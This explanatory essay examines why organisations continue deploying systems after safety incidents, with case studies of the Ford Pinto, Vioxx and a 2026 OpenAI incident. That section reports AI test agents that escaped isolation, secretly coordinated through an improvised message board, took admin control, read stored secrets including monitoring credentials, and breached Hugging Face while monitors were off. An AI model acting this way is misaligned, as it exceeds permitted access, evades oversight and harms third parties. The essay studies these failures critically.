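# How organisations justify continued deployment after safety incidents

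## What continuing after an incident means, and the two main explanations

Continued deployment means keeping a system in use, with or without changes, after it has harmed someone or behaved in a way its operator had meant to prevent. The system may be a car, an aircraft, a medicine, business software or an AI model, including a model that only the AI company's own staff use and test. Carmakers, airlines, drug companies and space agencies have all kept systems in use after incidents, sometimes reasonably and sometimes with terrible results.

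An organisation has several options after a safety incident. It can withdraw the system, as Merck did with the painkiller Vioxx in 2004. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) calls this the largest prescription-drug withdrawal in history. It can also restrict the system to fewer users or functions, patch the fault and continue, or change nothing and watch more closely. Or it can do nothing, which often means just filing the report. Stopping costs money immediately and it is clear who pays, while the harm from continuing is uncertain and often falls on people outside the organisation.

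The choice usually falls first to someone below the chief executive. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, Dennis Gioia (2013) describes becoming Ford's field recall coordinator in 1973, a year after joining the company from business school. The post was not senior, but its holder made the first recommendation on whether a fault justified a recall, a formal correction or withdrawal of a product already in use.

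The decision to continue may follow an incident, such as a Ford Pinto burning after a slow rear-end collision. It may also follow a near miss, an event that could have done serious harm but did not, through luck or because a last barrier held. Several space shuttle flights before the loss of *Challenger* in 1986 damaged their booster rockets but ended safely. Or it may follow adverse data, which are test results, reports or measurements suggesting that a system is less safe than people assumed. Ford crash-tested eleven vehicles, and eight suffered dangerous ruptures of the fuel tank. An organisation that wants to continue often adopts an interim measure, which is a warning, restriction or partial fix meant to make continued use acceptable until a full fix is ready. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that OpenAI resumed evaluations of its AI agents in 2026 after a partial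 fix.

Much then depends on the burden of proof, which determines whether a system keeps running until someone shows it is unsafe or stops until someone shows it is safe. Suppose three cars have caught fire and nobody knows why. Sales stop if the maker must show that the cars are safe, but continue if critics must show that they are dangerous. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) notes that under American car law, the regulator must find a defect and give the manufacturer a chance to argue that there is none before it can order a recall. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that is closer to requiring proof of safety. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that its responders must pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes.

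The burden of proof can also shift without anyone deciding to shift it. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) think this happened at NASA, where engineers once had to show that a shuttle was safe to fly but, under schedule pressure, those urging caution came to need proof that it was unsafe. The case for putting the burden on the operator is strongest where the possible harm is large and irreversible. Always putting it there may be unworkable. Gioia reckoned that on moral grounds he could have recommended recalling most of the vehicles on his safety list, and that a company that recalled every car with a potential problem would not stay in business.

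### Calculation or sincere belief

One explanation for why organisations so often continue after an incident is that managers see the harm, weigh it against the cost of stopping, and knowingly choose the money. In 1984, Robert Kagan and John Scholz called this kind of manager an "amoral calculator". The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, describes the model in order to challenge it. In the model, a manager under competitive pressure breaks a safety rule unless the expected penalty, discounted by the chance of delaying or escaping it, exceeds the gain. For example, a firm that would save $10 million by leaving a fault alone, and that expects a one-in-twenty chance of a $100 million penalty, leaves it alone because the expected penalty is only $5 million. The model is about law-breaking, but it can easily be extended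 to the many cases where continuing is legal, with lawsuits and lost sales in place of the fine.

The evidence for amoral calculation is thinner than its popularity suggests. Researchers have repeatedly found that firms under economic strain break more rules, which fits the model but doesn't show what managers were thinking. In a classic study of price-fixing among makers of heavy electrical equipment, executives admitted they had known their conduct was illegal and harmful. But Vaughan cites a 1989 review by Peter Grabosky of seventeen cases of misconduct, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. His cases all came from the public sector, where profit matters less, so they may understate how much calculation goes on in companies. Vaughan accepts that amoral calculation "explains many incidents", but objects that scholars have assumed it far more often than they have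 tested it.

The rival explanation is that people sincerely come to believe the system is safe enough. Its modern form begins with Barry Turner, who analysed 84 accident inquiry reports that the British government had published over eleven years. He concluded that disasters have a long incubation period, in which warnings pile up and nobody acts on them. Choo lists four patterns Turner saw in that period. People worked from wrong assumptions, so events that should have alarmed them did not. They had more information than they could sort, and often someone in the organisation had the relevant fact buried among irrelevant ones. They let breaches of precautions pass because the rules were ambiguous or nobody was sure how to respond. They were also reluctant to fear the worst.

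Vaughan coined the term normalization of deviance for the gradual process by which people come to treat a known anomaly as normal because it has not yet led to disaster. In her study of *Challenger*, engineers at first treated each new anomaly as an increased risk, then analysed it and reclassified it as acceptable. That anomaly then became the standard for judging the next one. This process did not require anyone to break a rule. On her reading, managers had followed NASA's procedures, although a presidential commission accused them of breaking rules, and following the procedures reassured everybody.

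Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy to explain why nobody outside the group steps in. The division of labour and the hierarchy keep safety information from the people who decide, although no one is hiding it. Specialists write in terms that other departments cannot follow, and summaries for senior staff leave things out. Even a rule that everyone must receive every report can backfire, because people who get too many reports stop reading them.

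Money and schedules matter in both accounts, so proof that managers were under pressure does not show which account is right. In the calculator model, managers knowingly weigh that pressure when they decide, whereas in Vaughan's account it has already shaped what seems reasonable to them. A bigger fine therefore changes the calculation for a manager who is weighing costs and benefits, but does little to influence one who sees no violation and expects no accident. Sincerity is not a full defence, though, because people can honestly come to believe something that the data in front of them never supported.

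### The Ford Pinto

The Pinto, the small car that Ford introduced in 1970 to compete with European and Japanese cars, is the case most people have in mind when they picture the amoral calculator. By Gioia's account, Ford took about 25 months to bring it to production, when the industry average was 43, and set limits of $2,000 in cost and 2,000 pounds in weight. Crash tests showed that the fuel tank often ruptured in rear impacts at about 31 miles per hour. Only three cars came through the eleven tests intact, and all three had some modification to protect the tank. By then Ford was well into making the production tools, which froze the basic design. Ford was not breaking the law, because the federal standard on fuel leakage was still only a proposal.

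*Pinto Madness* (1977), Mark Dowie's investigation for Mother Jones, accused Ford of rushing the Pinto to market even though its engineers had seen the fuel tank fail. The most damaging evidence was an internal memo comparing the costs and benefits of a modification. The modification would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million. It would prevent 180 deaths, valued at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, for a total benefit of $49.5 million. If this comparison was Ford's reason for leaving the Pinto unchanged, the decision was a clear case of amoral calculation.

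The law professor Gary Schwartz went back to the memo in 1991 and found that it concerned American cars in general, rather than Pintos or even Ford products in particular, according to a summary by the legal blog Overlawyered, a critic of product-liability suits. The size of the eventual Pinto recall supports this, since it involved about 1.4 million vehicles, roughly a ninth of the number in the table. Ford's analysts wrote the memo for the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and took the value of a life from the regulator's own figures. They were estimating costs to society, not what Ford might lose in court. The regulator's figures date from 1972, so the memo cannot record the reasoning behind a car already on sale in 1970. Gioia relied on Dowie here and repeats the mistaken version.

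Correcting the memo does not show that the Pinto's design was sound, because the crash tests and the pressure to leave the design alone were both real. How dangerous the car was on the road is a separate question. According to a paper quoted by The Autopian, the regulator counted 38 rear-end collisions with tank leakage or fire, and 27 deaths, from 1971 to 1977. The table sets out Schwartz's comparisons, as collected in *Polishing up the Pinto*.

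| Measure | Pinto | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents with fire, per million cars a year | 7.0 | 7.3 for small cars, 6.8 for all vehicles |
| Deaths from all causes, 1975 | 8.7% below average | average for subcompacts |
| Deaths from all causes, 1976 | 4.7% below average | average for subcompacts |
| Fatality rate in rear-end fires, 1975–1980 | about a fifth higher | other small cars |

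Only the last row concerns the fuel tank, and it is also the least reliable. The Pinto looks worse because the comparison group includes the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no tank at the back, but it also looks better because the later years include Pintos that Ford had already modified. The Pinto seems to have been an ordinary small car in most respects and somewhat worse in a rare kind of crash.

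In the recall office, Gioia took over about 100 active recall campaigns, more than half of them on safety. He treated a fault as a problem if reports were frequent or if he could trace the cause directly. The Pinto met neither test, because there were few reports of the cars burning and he could not trace the fires directly to a cause. One report included photographs of a wreck in which several people had died, but he filed it without flagging it. Later he saw a burned-out Pinto at a company depot, was revolted, and put the car up for a preliminary review. His colleagues wondered why he had raised it, and everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall.

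The office did not yet know about the crash tests. When it learned of them, it reopened the case and compared the Pinto with competing small cars. The group found that the Pinto was "merely the worst of a bad lot", since its tank burst at speeds not dramatically lower than its competitors' tanks did, and again voted against a recall. The group had judged whether the car was much worse than its rivals instead of whether it was safe. Ford agreed to a recall only in 1978, after an NHTSA investigation, and fitted a longer filler pipe, a new cap seal and a plastic shield for the tank.

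Gioia, who later became a professor of management, explains his votes through what psychologists call a script, a mental template for recognising a kind of situation and deciding how to respond. He had seen reports like the Pinto's hundreds of times, and they matched his template for ordinary accidents. After months of suppressing his feelings, muted emotion had become part of the routine. Company language reinforced this, since the legal office forbade staff to use the word "problem" in public and preferred "condition". He admits that the account may seem self-serving, and he wrote it long after the events. However, he drove a Pinto himself throughout this period and later sold it to his sister, which is strong evidence of his sincerity.

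The recall office fits the sincere-belief account better than the calculator account, but not perfectly. Gioia calls the first vote "a good business decision, even if people might be dying", which suggests he had some idea of the trade-off. The missing crash tests look like structural secrecy, since one part of Ford held data that another needed, but his account doesn't rule out that somebody withheld them on purpose. Lee and Ermann (1999) go further in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, drawing on original documents and interviews with people involved. They argue that Ford never made a "decision" to market an unsafe car, and that the Pinto was the routine product of separate departments, each doing its own job within the industry and legal conditions of the time.

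### The same explanation applied to AI developers

In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues argued that the companies building the most advanced AI systems are drifting in the way Vaughan described. They drew four mechanisms from research on organisational failure and illustrated them with *Challenger*, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX.

Production pressure from schedules, cost and competition makes safety work look like an obstacle. Among AI companies, the authors point to commercial rivalry and the contest between the United States and China. False assurance from prior success means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety, so each model released without a catastrophe lowers the safety standard for the next. The authors see structural secrecy in the separation of safety teams from product teams and leadership, and in the public resignations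 of safety researchers who said their companies put products first. The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. They consider it the most advanced of the four because developers largely write, run and enforce the tests that are supposed to constrain them.

The pattern is plausible, though the authors acknowledge that they have not proved it. Normalization would produce resignations and rewritten safety policies, but so would a company learning how to handle a hard problem. The authors suggest distinguishing the two by checking whether successive revisions of a company's safety policy follow new safety information or competitors' moves. They have not yet run this test. They also concede that a theory based on hardware is an awkward fit for AI. An engineer can remove a rocket seal and measure its erosion, whereas it is often unclear whether an AI model's behaviour is an anomaly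 at all.

Lemieux and Abouzeid are more cautious, and present evidence supports their caution. They examined AI evaluations that went wrong in 2026 at OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. All three organisations had run the tests without the safeguards used in products, the institute by design, and at OpenAI early signals were not escalated. Lemieux and Abouzeid accept that this resembles Turner's incubation period, but they treat normalization of deviance as a hypothesis because one episode per organisation cannot show repeated acceptance. Showing that would require a record of how staff at one company judged each of a series of anomalies. Vaughan had more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents, and her record of decisions ran from 1977 to the launch in 1986. No comparable record is public for any AI developer.

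### What the inquiries leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from cases that went wrong. Turner read accident inquiries, which leave out cases where no accident happened. Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization in every industry it covered, from rail to healthcare. But the review covered studies that applied the concept, so the researchers in those studies were already looking for normalization.

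The gap matters for judging whether carrying on is a mistake. Even if ignored warnings lay behind every one of Turner's 84 reports, we still wouldn't know whether such warnings come before a disaster one time in three or one time in three thousand. Gioia's account lacks the same information on a smaller scale. He set aside hundreds of similar reports by the same rule that failed him on the Pinto, and he does not record how many turned out to be harmless. Organisations that stopped in time are also missing from the evidence, since an accident that never happened leaves little for an inquiry to examine.

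Hindsight distorts the cases that do get studied, because people who know the outcome can pick out the reports that mattered from all the others. According to Vaughan, the booster damage that the public saw as a clear signal of danger after *Challenger* had looked weak, mixed or routine to the engineers who assessed it. This is a reason to be careful about blaming people who had to judge such reports without knowing the outcome. It excuses less when they already had the key evidence, as they had the crash tests at Ford's second vote. For several years after he began teaching the case, Gioia remained convinced that he had voted correctly. He later came to think that he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road, and he mentions no new fact about the Pinto that changed his mind.

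## How warnings reach, or fail to reach, the people who can stop a system

When Gioia filed the photographs of a burned Pinto without flagging them, his superiors had no decision to make. Warnings often start with someone like him, who works close to the system but is too junior to stop it. That person has to notice a problem and decide to report it. A superior then has to take the report seriously and usually has to pass a shorter version to someone with less time. The warning can be lost at any of these steps.

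Leaders can miss most warnings even when the people below them are fairly conscientious. If warnings have to go through four people, and each passes on 80 percent of those they receive, only about 41 percent reach the top. This calculation is a simplification, because a determined employee can go around a boss, and a manager who dismissed a team's last warning will probably dismiss its next one.

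### Deciding whether to speak

People are reluctant to pass on bad news even when they did not cause it and have nothing to lose by sharing it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". Earlier research had suggested the same, but its participants may just have been protecting their image. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed their experiment to rule out other influences, such as obvious rewards or punishments for the messenger and how the recipient had treated the messenger before. Participants learned that another person in the study should phone home about either good or bad news, and they passed on the good news more readily.

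The effect also appears between strangers. In a 1979 field experiment, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card carried good or bad news for its addressee, either important or trivial. Finders returned more of the cards with good news, but only when the news was important, and not in Madrid. This is a concern for safety because important bad news is what an organisation most needs to hear. The result may not apply as strongly to engineers, though, since they are paid to report faults and the finders had no duty to return the cards.

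Researchers disagree about why people hold back bad news. Earlier work suggested that messengers mainly worry about how they will look. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, a later experiment with 309 people, varied whether the news was good or bad and whether the recipient got in touch face to face, by text message or by email. People were more reluctant to pass on bad news than good, and the channel made no difference. The results fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a worry about how the messenger would look. If that is right, an anonymous reporting line may help less than its designers hope, because it protects the messenger from blame but does not make the news less upsetting.

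Employees risk more by speaking up than people in a laboratory do. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes, who worked in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising. Thirty-four could recall at least one important concern they had felt unable to raise, and only around half were generally comfortable speaking up. The subject they most often kept to themselves, at 37.5 percent, was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss. A warning about a product can easily touch on that subject, because it may imply criticism of the people who designed or approved the product.

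Employees told Milliken and her colleagues that they stayed silent mainly because they feared being labelled negatively or damaging a relationship. The belief that speaking up would make no difference came third, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence*. One employee thought a comment would be "unlikely to change anything". Morrison later ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys with Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, one survey of healthcare workers and one across many industries. According to NYU Stern's summary, they found that feeling powerless relative to others at work was a key cause of silence.

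The 34 out of 40 are people who had kept quiet at least once, so the figure doesn't show what share of warnings goes unspoken. The interviewees were business students with office jobs, describing their own past behaviour, and the study didn't establish how many of the unspoken concerns were correct. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a larger survey with a similar result. In that Industry Week survey of 845 line managers, only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. An engineer on the shop floor would normally take a concern to one of these supervisors first.

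### Deciding whether to listen

A warning can also reach the person in charge and be ignored. Michael Cuellar, Mark Keil and Roy Johnson call this the deaf effect, and studied it in software projects, where managers often carry on after being told that a project is in serious trouble. For *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), they asked participants to play a manager who receives such a warning and must decide whether to continue. Participants were more willing to continue when the person reporting the problem lacked credibility. In that case, they treated the message as less relevant and saw less risk in going ahead.

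Managers cannot investigate every complaint, so it is reasonable for them to consider who is speaking. But credibility tends to follow rank and job title, and the person who has seen the fault may be new, junior or in the wrong department. The participants in the role-play had no budget or reputation at stake in the project, and a real manager who had personally approved it might be even less willing to listen. Employees' silence and managers' failure to listen probably reinforce each other, because employees who see a manager ignore one warning have good reason to think another would be pointless.

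A warning may also lose unwelcome points before it is delivered. Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974) discuss a 1958 experiment in which Wilbur Schramm and Wayne Danielson gave people arguments for and against lowering the voting age. The participants were told that the arguments would help with a speech, in a contest sponsored by a group that either supported or opposed the change. A week later, they were better at remembering the points their expected audience would like. Manis and colleagues doubted that the audience was the whole explanation. If it was even part of the explanation, an engineer preparing to brief a manager who is keen to launch may forget some of the unwelcome points.

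Summarising a warning also weakens it, because explaining a doubt takes many words. An engineer might write that a system is doing something it should not be able to do, that nobody knows why, and that it may be connected to last month's fault. After two summaries, this could easily become "unusual activity, under investigation". The shorter version is true, but a senior manager reading it would see no reason to stop the system.

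### OpenAI's decisions from May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools.) The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

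This case is simpler than most because no customer would have lost anything if OpenAI had paused these tests, whereas a drug company that withdraws a medicine takes it away from patients who benefit from it. Pausing would have meant a delay and a later measurement of what the models could do.

The first known sighting was in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board that let agents in separate runs contact each other, and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. The report does not name the team or anyone it told. The team clearly knew something was wrong, but it is unclear whether anyone with the power to stop the runs also knew.

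The delay was worse than it looked because much of this activity took place while the models were still in training. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some of the agents for probing their surroundings and for communicating through unauthorised channels. The prototype was trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were both available, so carrying on probably strengthened the fault, whereas a badly placed fuel tank stays as dangerous as it was when the car left the factory.

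On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, which were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. OpenAI has not published their reasons, or said who, if anyone, had to approve the advice.

The responders' decision not to recommend a pause on June 27 is the hardest in the record to defend. At other points the people in charge were missing important facts, but this time the responders had found the unauthorised channel. They do not seem to have known how far things had gone, since agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service only the day before. The agents kept it for more than a week. Because the alarm was real, the 30-minute rule that OpenAI has since adopted for its most severe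 alerts would probably have required a pause.

The advice has an innocent explanation. Responders who know that a hacking test is running will expect to see behaviour that looks like hacking, much as Gioia expected to see reports of burned cars. They may also have dealt with dozens of similar alerts that came to nothing. OpenAI has not said how many, so it is hard to judge how unreasonable the advice looked at the time. Even so, the responders had seen agents in separate runs passing each other notes, which is different from an agent attacking the target it has been given.

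The next chance came when the agents' activity knocked out the internal service late on July 4. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, and this time the responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and blocked the route the agents had used. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. A rebuilt version was running by July 6, and the cyber tests resumed on July 7.

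As a response to a security flaw, this was quick and thorough. But OpenAI says the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders handling the incident, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. The rebuild wiped the board only as a side effect. The leaders had closed one route without understanding that the agents were sharing what they learned and looking for other routes. Had they known, they might still have restarted the tests, but they would have been deciding whether to trust the agents as well as the repaired software.

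The interim measure lasted about two days. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8, and had built a new message board by that afternoon. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI made no decision to continue during those days because nobody there knew that one was needed.

They might have known if OpenAI had been running its chain-of-thought monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published alongside the technical report, OpenAI explains that it used these monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the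 monitors used in its investigation with hindsight about this incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody did on June 27.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on July 19 another alert went off inside OpenAI, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. These included credentials for the company's own monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting, and said so publicly on July 21.

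OpenAI accepts some of the blame, but more in its blog post than in its technical report. The report says early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the post says they "should have" and that weak escalation contributed to the incident. Almost everything known about the decisions in May and June comes from these two documents. Three outside researchers examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), but OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). That period excludes the late-May sighting, the June 27 advice and the July 5 response.

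### The warnings that did reach the top

OpenAI's account mostly describes signals that did not rise high enough in the company. But a month later, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, warning that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The article's three reporters saw the messages. Executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the two employees, the company added no further security measures.

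The executives replied to the warning and gave a reason for carrying on, so the headline word "ignored" is not quite right. Their response is closer to the deaf effect than to a lost message. The employees had also identified the right weakness when they complained about monitoring during tests, because the monitors that might have caught the agents in July were not running on the tests. However, a general complaint about monitoring is not a prediction that agents will break into another company, and executives at a large AI developer presumably receive many such complaints.

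OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company was committed to safety and took every report and concern seriously, according to a Chinese summary of the article by Yang Liang (2026). He pointed to internal channels for raising concerns, and said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that it needed to improve faster. Pointing to internal channels is a weak answer to this complaint, since the two employees had already emailed the company's leadership.

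Yang's summary also gives some evidence of who could have acted. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many daily security decisions, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. That doesn't show that Brockman or Stuckey saw the alerts of May and June or wrote the replies to the emails.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that staff had been raising security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Their main worry was that outsiders, including foreign governments, could steal OpenAI's technology, which is a different danger from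 agents escaping a test. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme working. One of the five said that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, which, if true, shows that it could shift resources quickly once the harm had happened.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). The company said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. Even if they had, colleagues who saw the firings could conclude that criticism is risky, and the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed had often kept quiet over much smaller threats than losing a job.

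### Structural secrecy or production pressure

Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy explains the July 7 restart well. One group at OpenAI knew about the message board, another group decided when the tests could resume, and there is no sign that anybody hid anything. The division of labour probably made this more likely. To a security engineer, the events of July 5 looked like compromised software that needed repair. A researcher who studies how models misbehave might have been more interested in why agents in separate runs were cooperating. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. At General Motors, different departments similarly held different parts of the evidence about the company's faulty ignition switch.

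Production pressure is a better explanation of why so few people were in a position to notice. In their answer to the emails, the executives tied the speed of testing directly to the release date. However, OpenAI had no plans to release the prototype that did most of the damage, so pressure to release could have affected it only indirectly, by setting the general pace and habits of testing. GPT-5.6 Sol, though, was in the same tests and was later released.

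Neither explanation accounts well for June 27. The responders had the key facts, so secrecy did not stop them from recommending a pause, and there is no public evidence that anyone mentioned a deadline. They may have misjudged an ambiguous situation. Vaughan would add that pressure can work without anyone mentioning it, by making a pause seem like an overreaction. That could well be true here, but it is hard to test. One way would be to compare this decision with how on-call staff handled similar alerts when no release was close. It would also help to know whom the responders told.

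Each explanation also suits the people who offer it. OpenAI looks less bad if its leaders did not know than if they knew and went ahead, so an account that blames poor escalation deserves some suspicion. The employees who blame competition are mostly anonymous, and some may have lost arguments inside the company. The strongest evidence is probably the email exchange, because it dates from before the incident and reporters have read it. It supports production pressure as an explanation only for the monitoring, and does not explain why the tests resumed in July.

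The two explanations call for different remedies. If the main problem was that information stayed in the wrong part of the company, clearer rules on when to escalate, which OpenAI has promised, should help a good deal. Those rules would have done little for the two employees, whose warning had already reached the executives. A warning like theirs could stop a test only if it reached someone who had the authority to stop it and was not also responsible for releasing the model on time.

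## How adverse data are explained away

A warning can reach someone with the power to act and still have no effect if that person finds a reason to discount it. The reason may be honest, since measurements are noisy and accidents have several causes. But people mostly use the same few arguments whether they are correctly dismissing a false alarm or wrongly dismissing a real one.

One argument is that something else caused the adverse result. This is ordinary scientific reasoning and often right. It is sound when the other cause is large enough to explain the whole effect and someone tests it, but it becomes an evasion if the organisation treats the question as settled as soon as anyone suggests an alternative.

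People also argue that there are too few cases to act on. Small numbers do mislead, but the danger could be larger than they suggest as well as smaller, so they can't show that a system is safe. Someone using this argument in good faith works out how often chance alone would produce such a result, and says how many more cases would change the decision. If the cases are deaths, that person also has to justify waiting for more deaths.

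Blaming the operator is sometimes justified too. In 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine and crashed, and regulators grounded the type worldwide. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the DC-10 returned to service because investigators found that maintenance workers had damaged the plane by misusing a forklift to reattach the engine. This was a real cause, supported by physical evidence. But if other competent people would make the same mistake, replacing or retraining one crew leaves the danger in place.

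It is hard to spot when an organisation has left out late or awkward cases, because every analysis needs a closing date and rules about what to count. The rules are fair if the analysts wrote them before seeing the results and applied them equally to benefits and harms. Publishing the result with and without the disputed cases also helps readers see how much the exclusions matter.

Finally, an organisation can accept all the facts but class the problem as something other than a safety issue, as General Motors did when it treated stalling engines as a matter of customer convenience. Some sorting is unavoidable. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports that Boeing sends the American aviation regulator, the FAA, about 4,000 reports a year under its safety programme, and that only 50 to 100 of them lead to mandatory orders. But a classification assumes something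 about what the fault can do, so it is reliable only if the organisation is willing to check that assumption against each new case.

### Vioxx and the naproxen hypothesis

Merck designed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to relieve pain with less damage to the stomach than older painkillers caused. To demonstrate this, researchers in the VIGOR trial gave about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller, and followed them for a median of nine months. They excluded people who needed aspirin for their hearts. The trial had no placebo group, because patients in that much pain need treatment. If one group did worse, the trial therefore could not show whether that group's drug was harmful or the other drug was protective.

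Vioxx did protect the stomach. Patients taking it had 56 confirmed ulcers, bleeds and similar events, against 121 on naproxen. But the results published in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 2000 also included 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and 4 in the naproxen group. Merck explained the difference by saying that naproxen protected the heart and Vioxx was harmless to it. This was reasonable, since naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood platelets less likely to clot.

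The journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, later disclosed in *Expression of Concern* that the data submitted to them had omitted three heart attacks, all among Vioxx patients. The corrected count was 20 heart attacks among Vioxx patients and 4 in the comparison group.

If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented 16 of 20 heart attacks, a reduction of 80 percent, or 76 percent on the published count. Aspirin, the best-studied drug of this kind, cut heart attacks by 44 percent in a large trial of American doctors, and reductions of a quarter to a third were more typical elsewhere. If naproxen matched aspirin's 44 percent, the naproxen group would have had about 7 heart attacks without its protection, instead of 4. The Vioxx group had 20, so Vioxx would still have nearly tripled the risk.

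There were only 24 heart attacks, so chance could have exaggerated the gap. On the published count, the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, put naproxen's supposed protection between 29 and 94 percent. A reader in 2000 could therefore believe that naproxen was about as good as aspirin and that chance explained the rest of the gap. Restoring the three missing cases raises the bottom of the range to 41 percent, so even the lowest value would require naproxen to have come close to aspirin's best result. Naproxen's real effect seems to have been much smaller, perhaps 14 percent in pooled observational studies.

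The hypothesis also mattered less to patients than one might think from the argument about it. Whichever explanation was right, someone choosing between the two drugs had to weigh a higher risk of heart attack on Vioxx against a lower risk of stomach bleeding.

### The monitoring board and the closing date

VIGOR had a data and safety monitoring board, a panel of experts who review results during a trial and can recommend stopping it. According to minutes that emerged in later litigation, the board learned in November 1999 that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. Its members found the trend disconcerting but thought the numbers were small, and let the trial continue.

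The numbers were large enough to take seriously. If the drugs had been equally risky, chance would have produced such an uneven split less than once in a thousand trials. Monitoring boards rightly ask for stronger evidence than usual, because repeated checks of accumulating data will eventually produce a false alarm. The lack of a placebo group was a better reason to hesitate, because it left unclear which drug was responsible. But that uncertainty was also a reason to find out quickly, and the board did ask Merck to plan a separate analysis of heart problems.

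Merck stopped counting heart events for that analysis on 10 February 2000, about a month before it stopped counting stomach events. The three missing heart attacks happened between the two dates. Merck has said that it specified the cut-off in advance and followed it. But this meant that Merck counted the drug's main benefit for about a month longer than its main harm, which is hard to defend even if it chose the dates in advance.

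A reply to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* points out that Merck presented the three cases publicly at an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in February 2001, and that the journal's editor admitted under oath to knowing of them from that August. This is a fair answer to a charge of total concealment, but doctors who had read only the article would still not have known about the cases.

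### The deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

If the naproxen hypothesis was right, Vioxx should have looked no more dangerous than a placebo. Merck could test this because it was already comparing the two in trials of whether the drug could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive Impairment* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) uses company documents from the litigation to reconstruct what Merck knew about deaths in two of these trials, protocols 091 and 078.

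In April 2001, a Merck statistician counted deaths by the intention-to-treat method, which keeps patients in their original group even if they stop taking the drug. Deaths were about three times as frequent on Vioxx, and the excess was statistically significant in each trial. In July, Merck sent the FDA a safety report with different counts.

| Trial | Deaths in the April internal analysis (Vioxx / placebo) | Deaths in the July report to the FDA (Vioxx / placebo) |
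|---|---|---|
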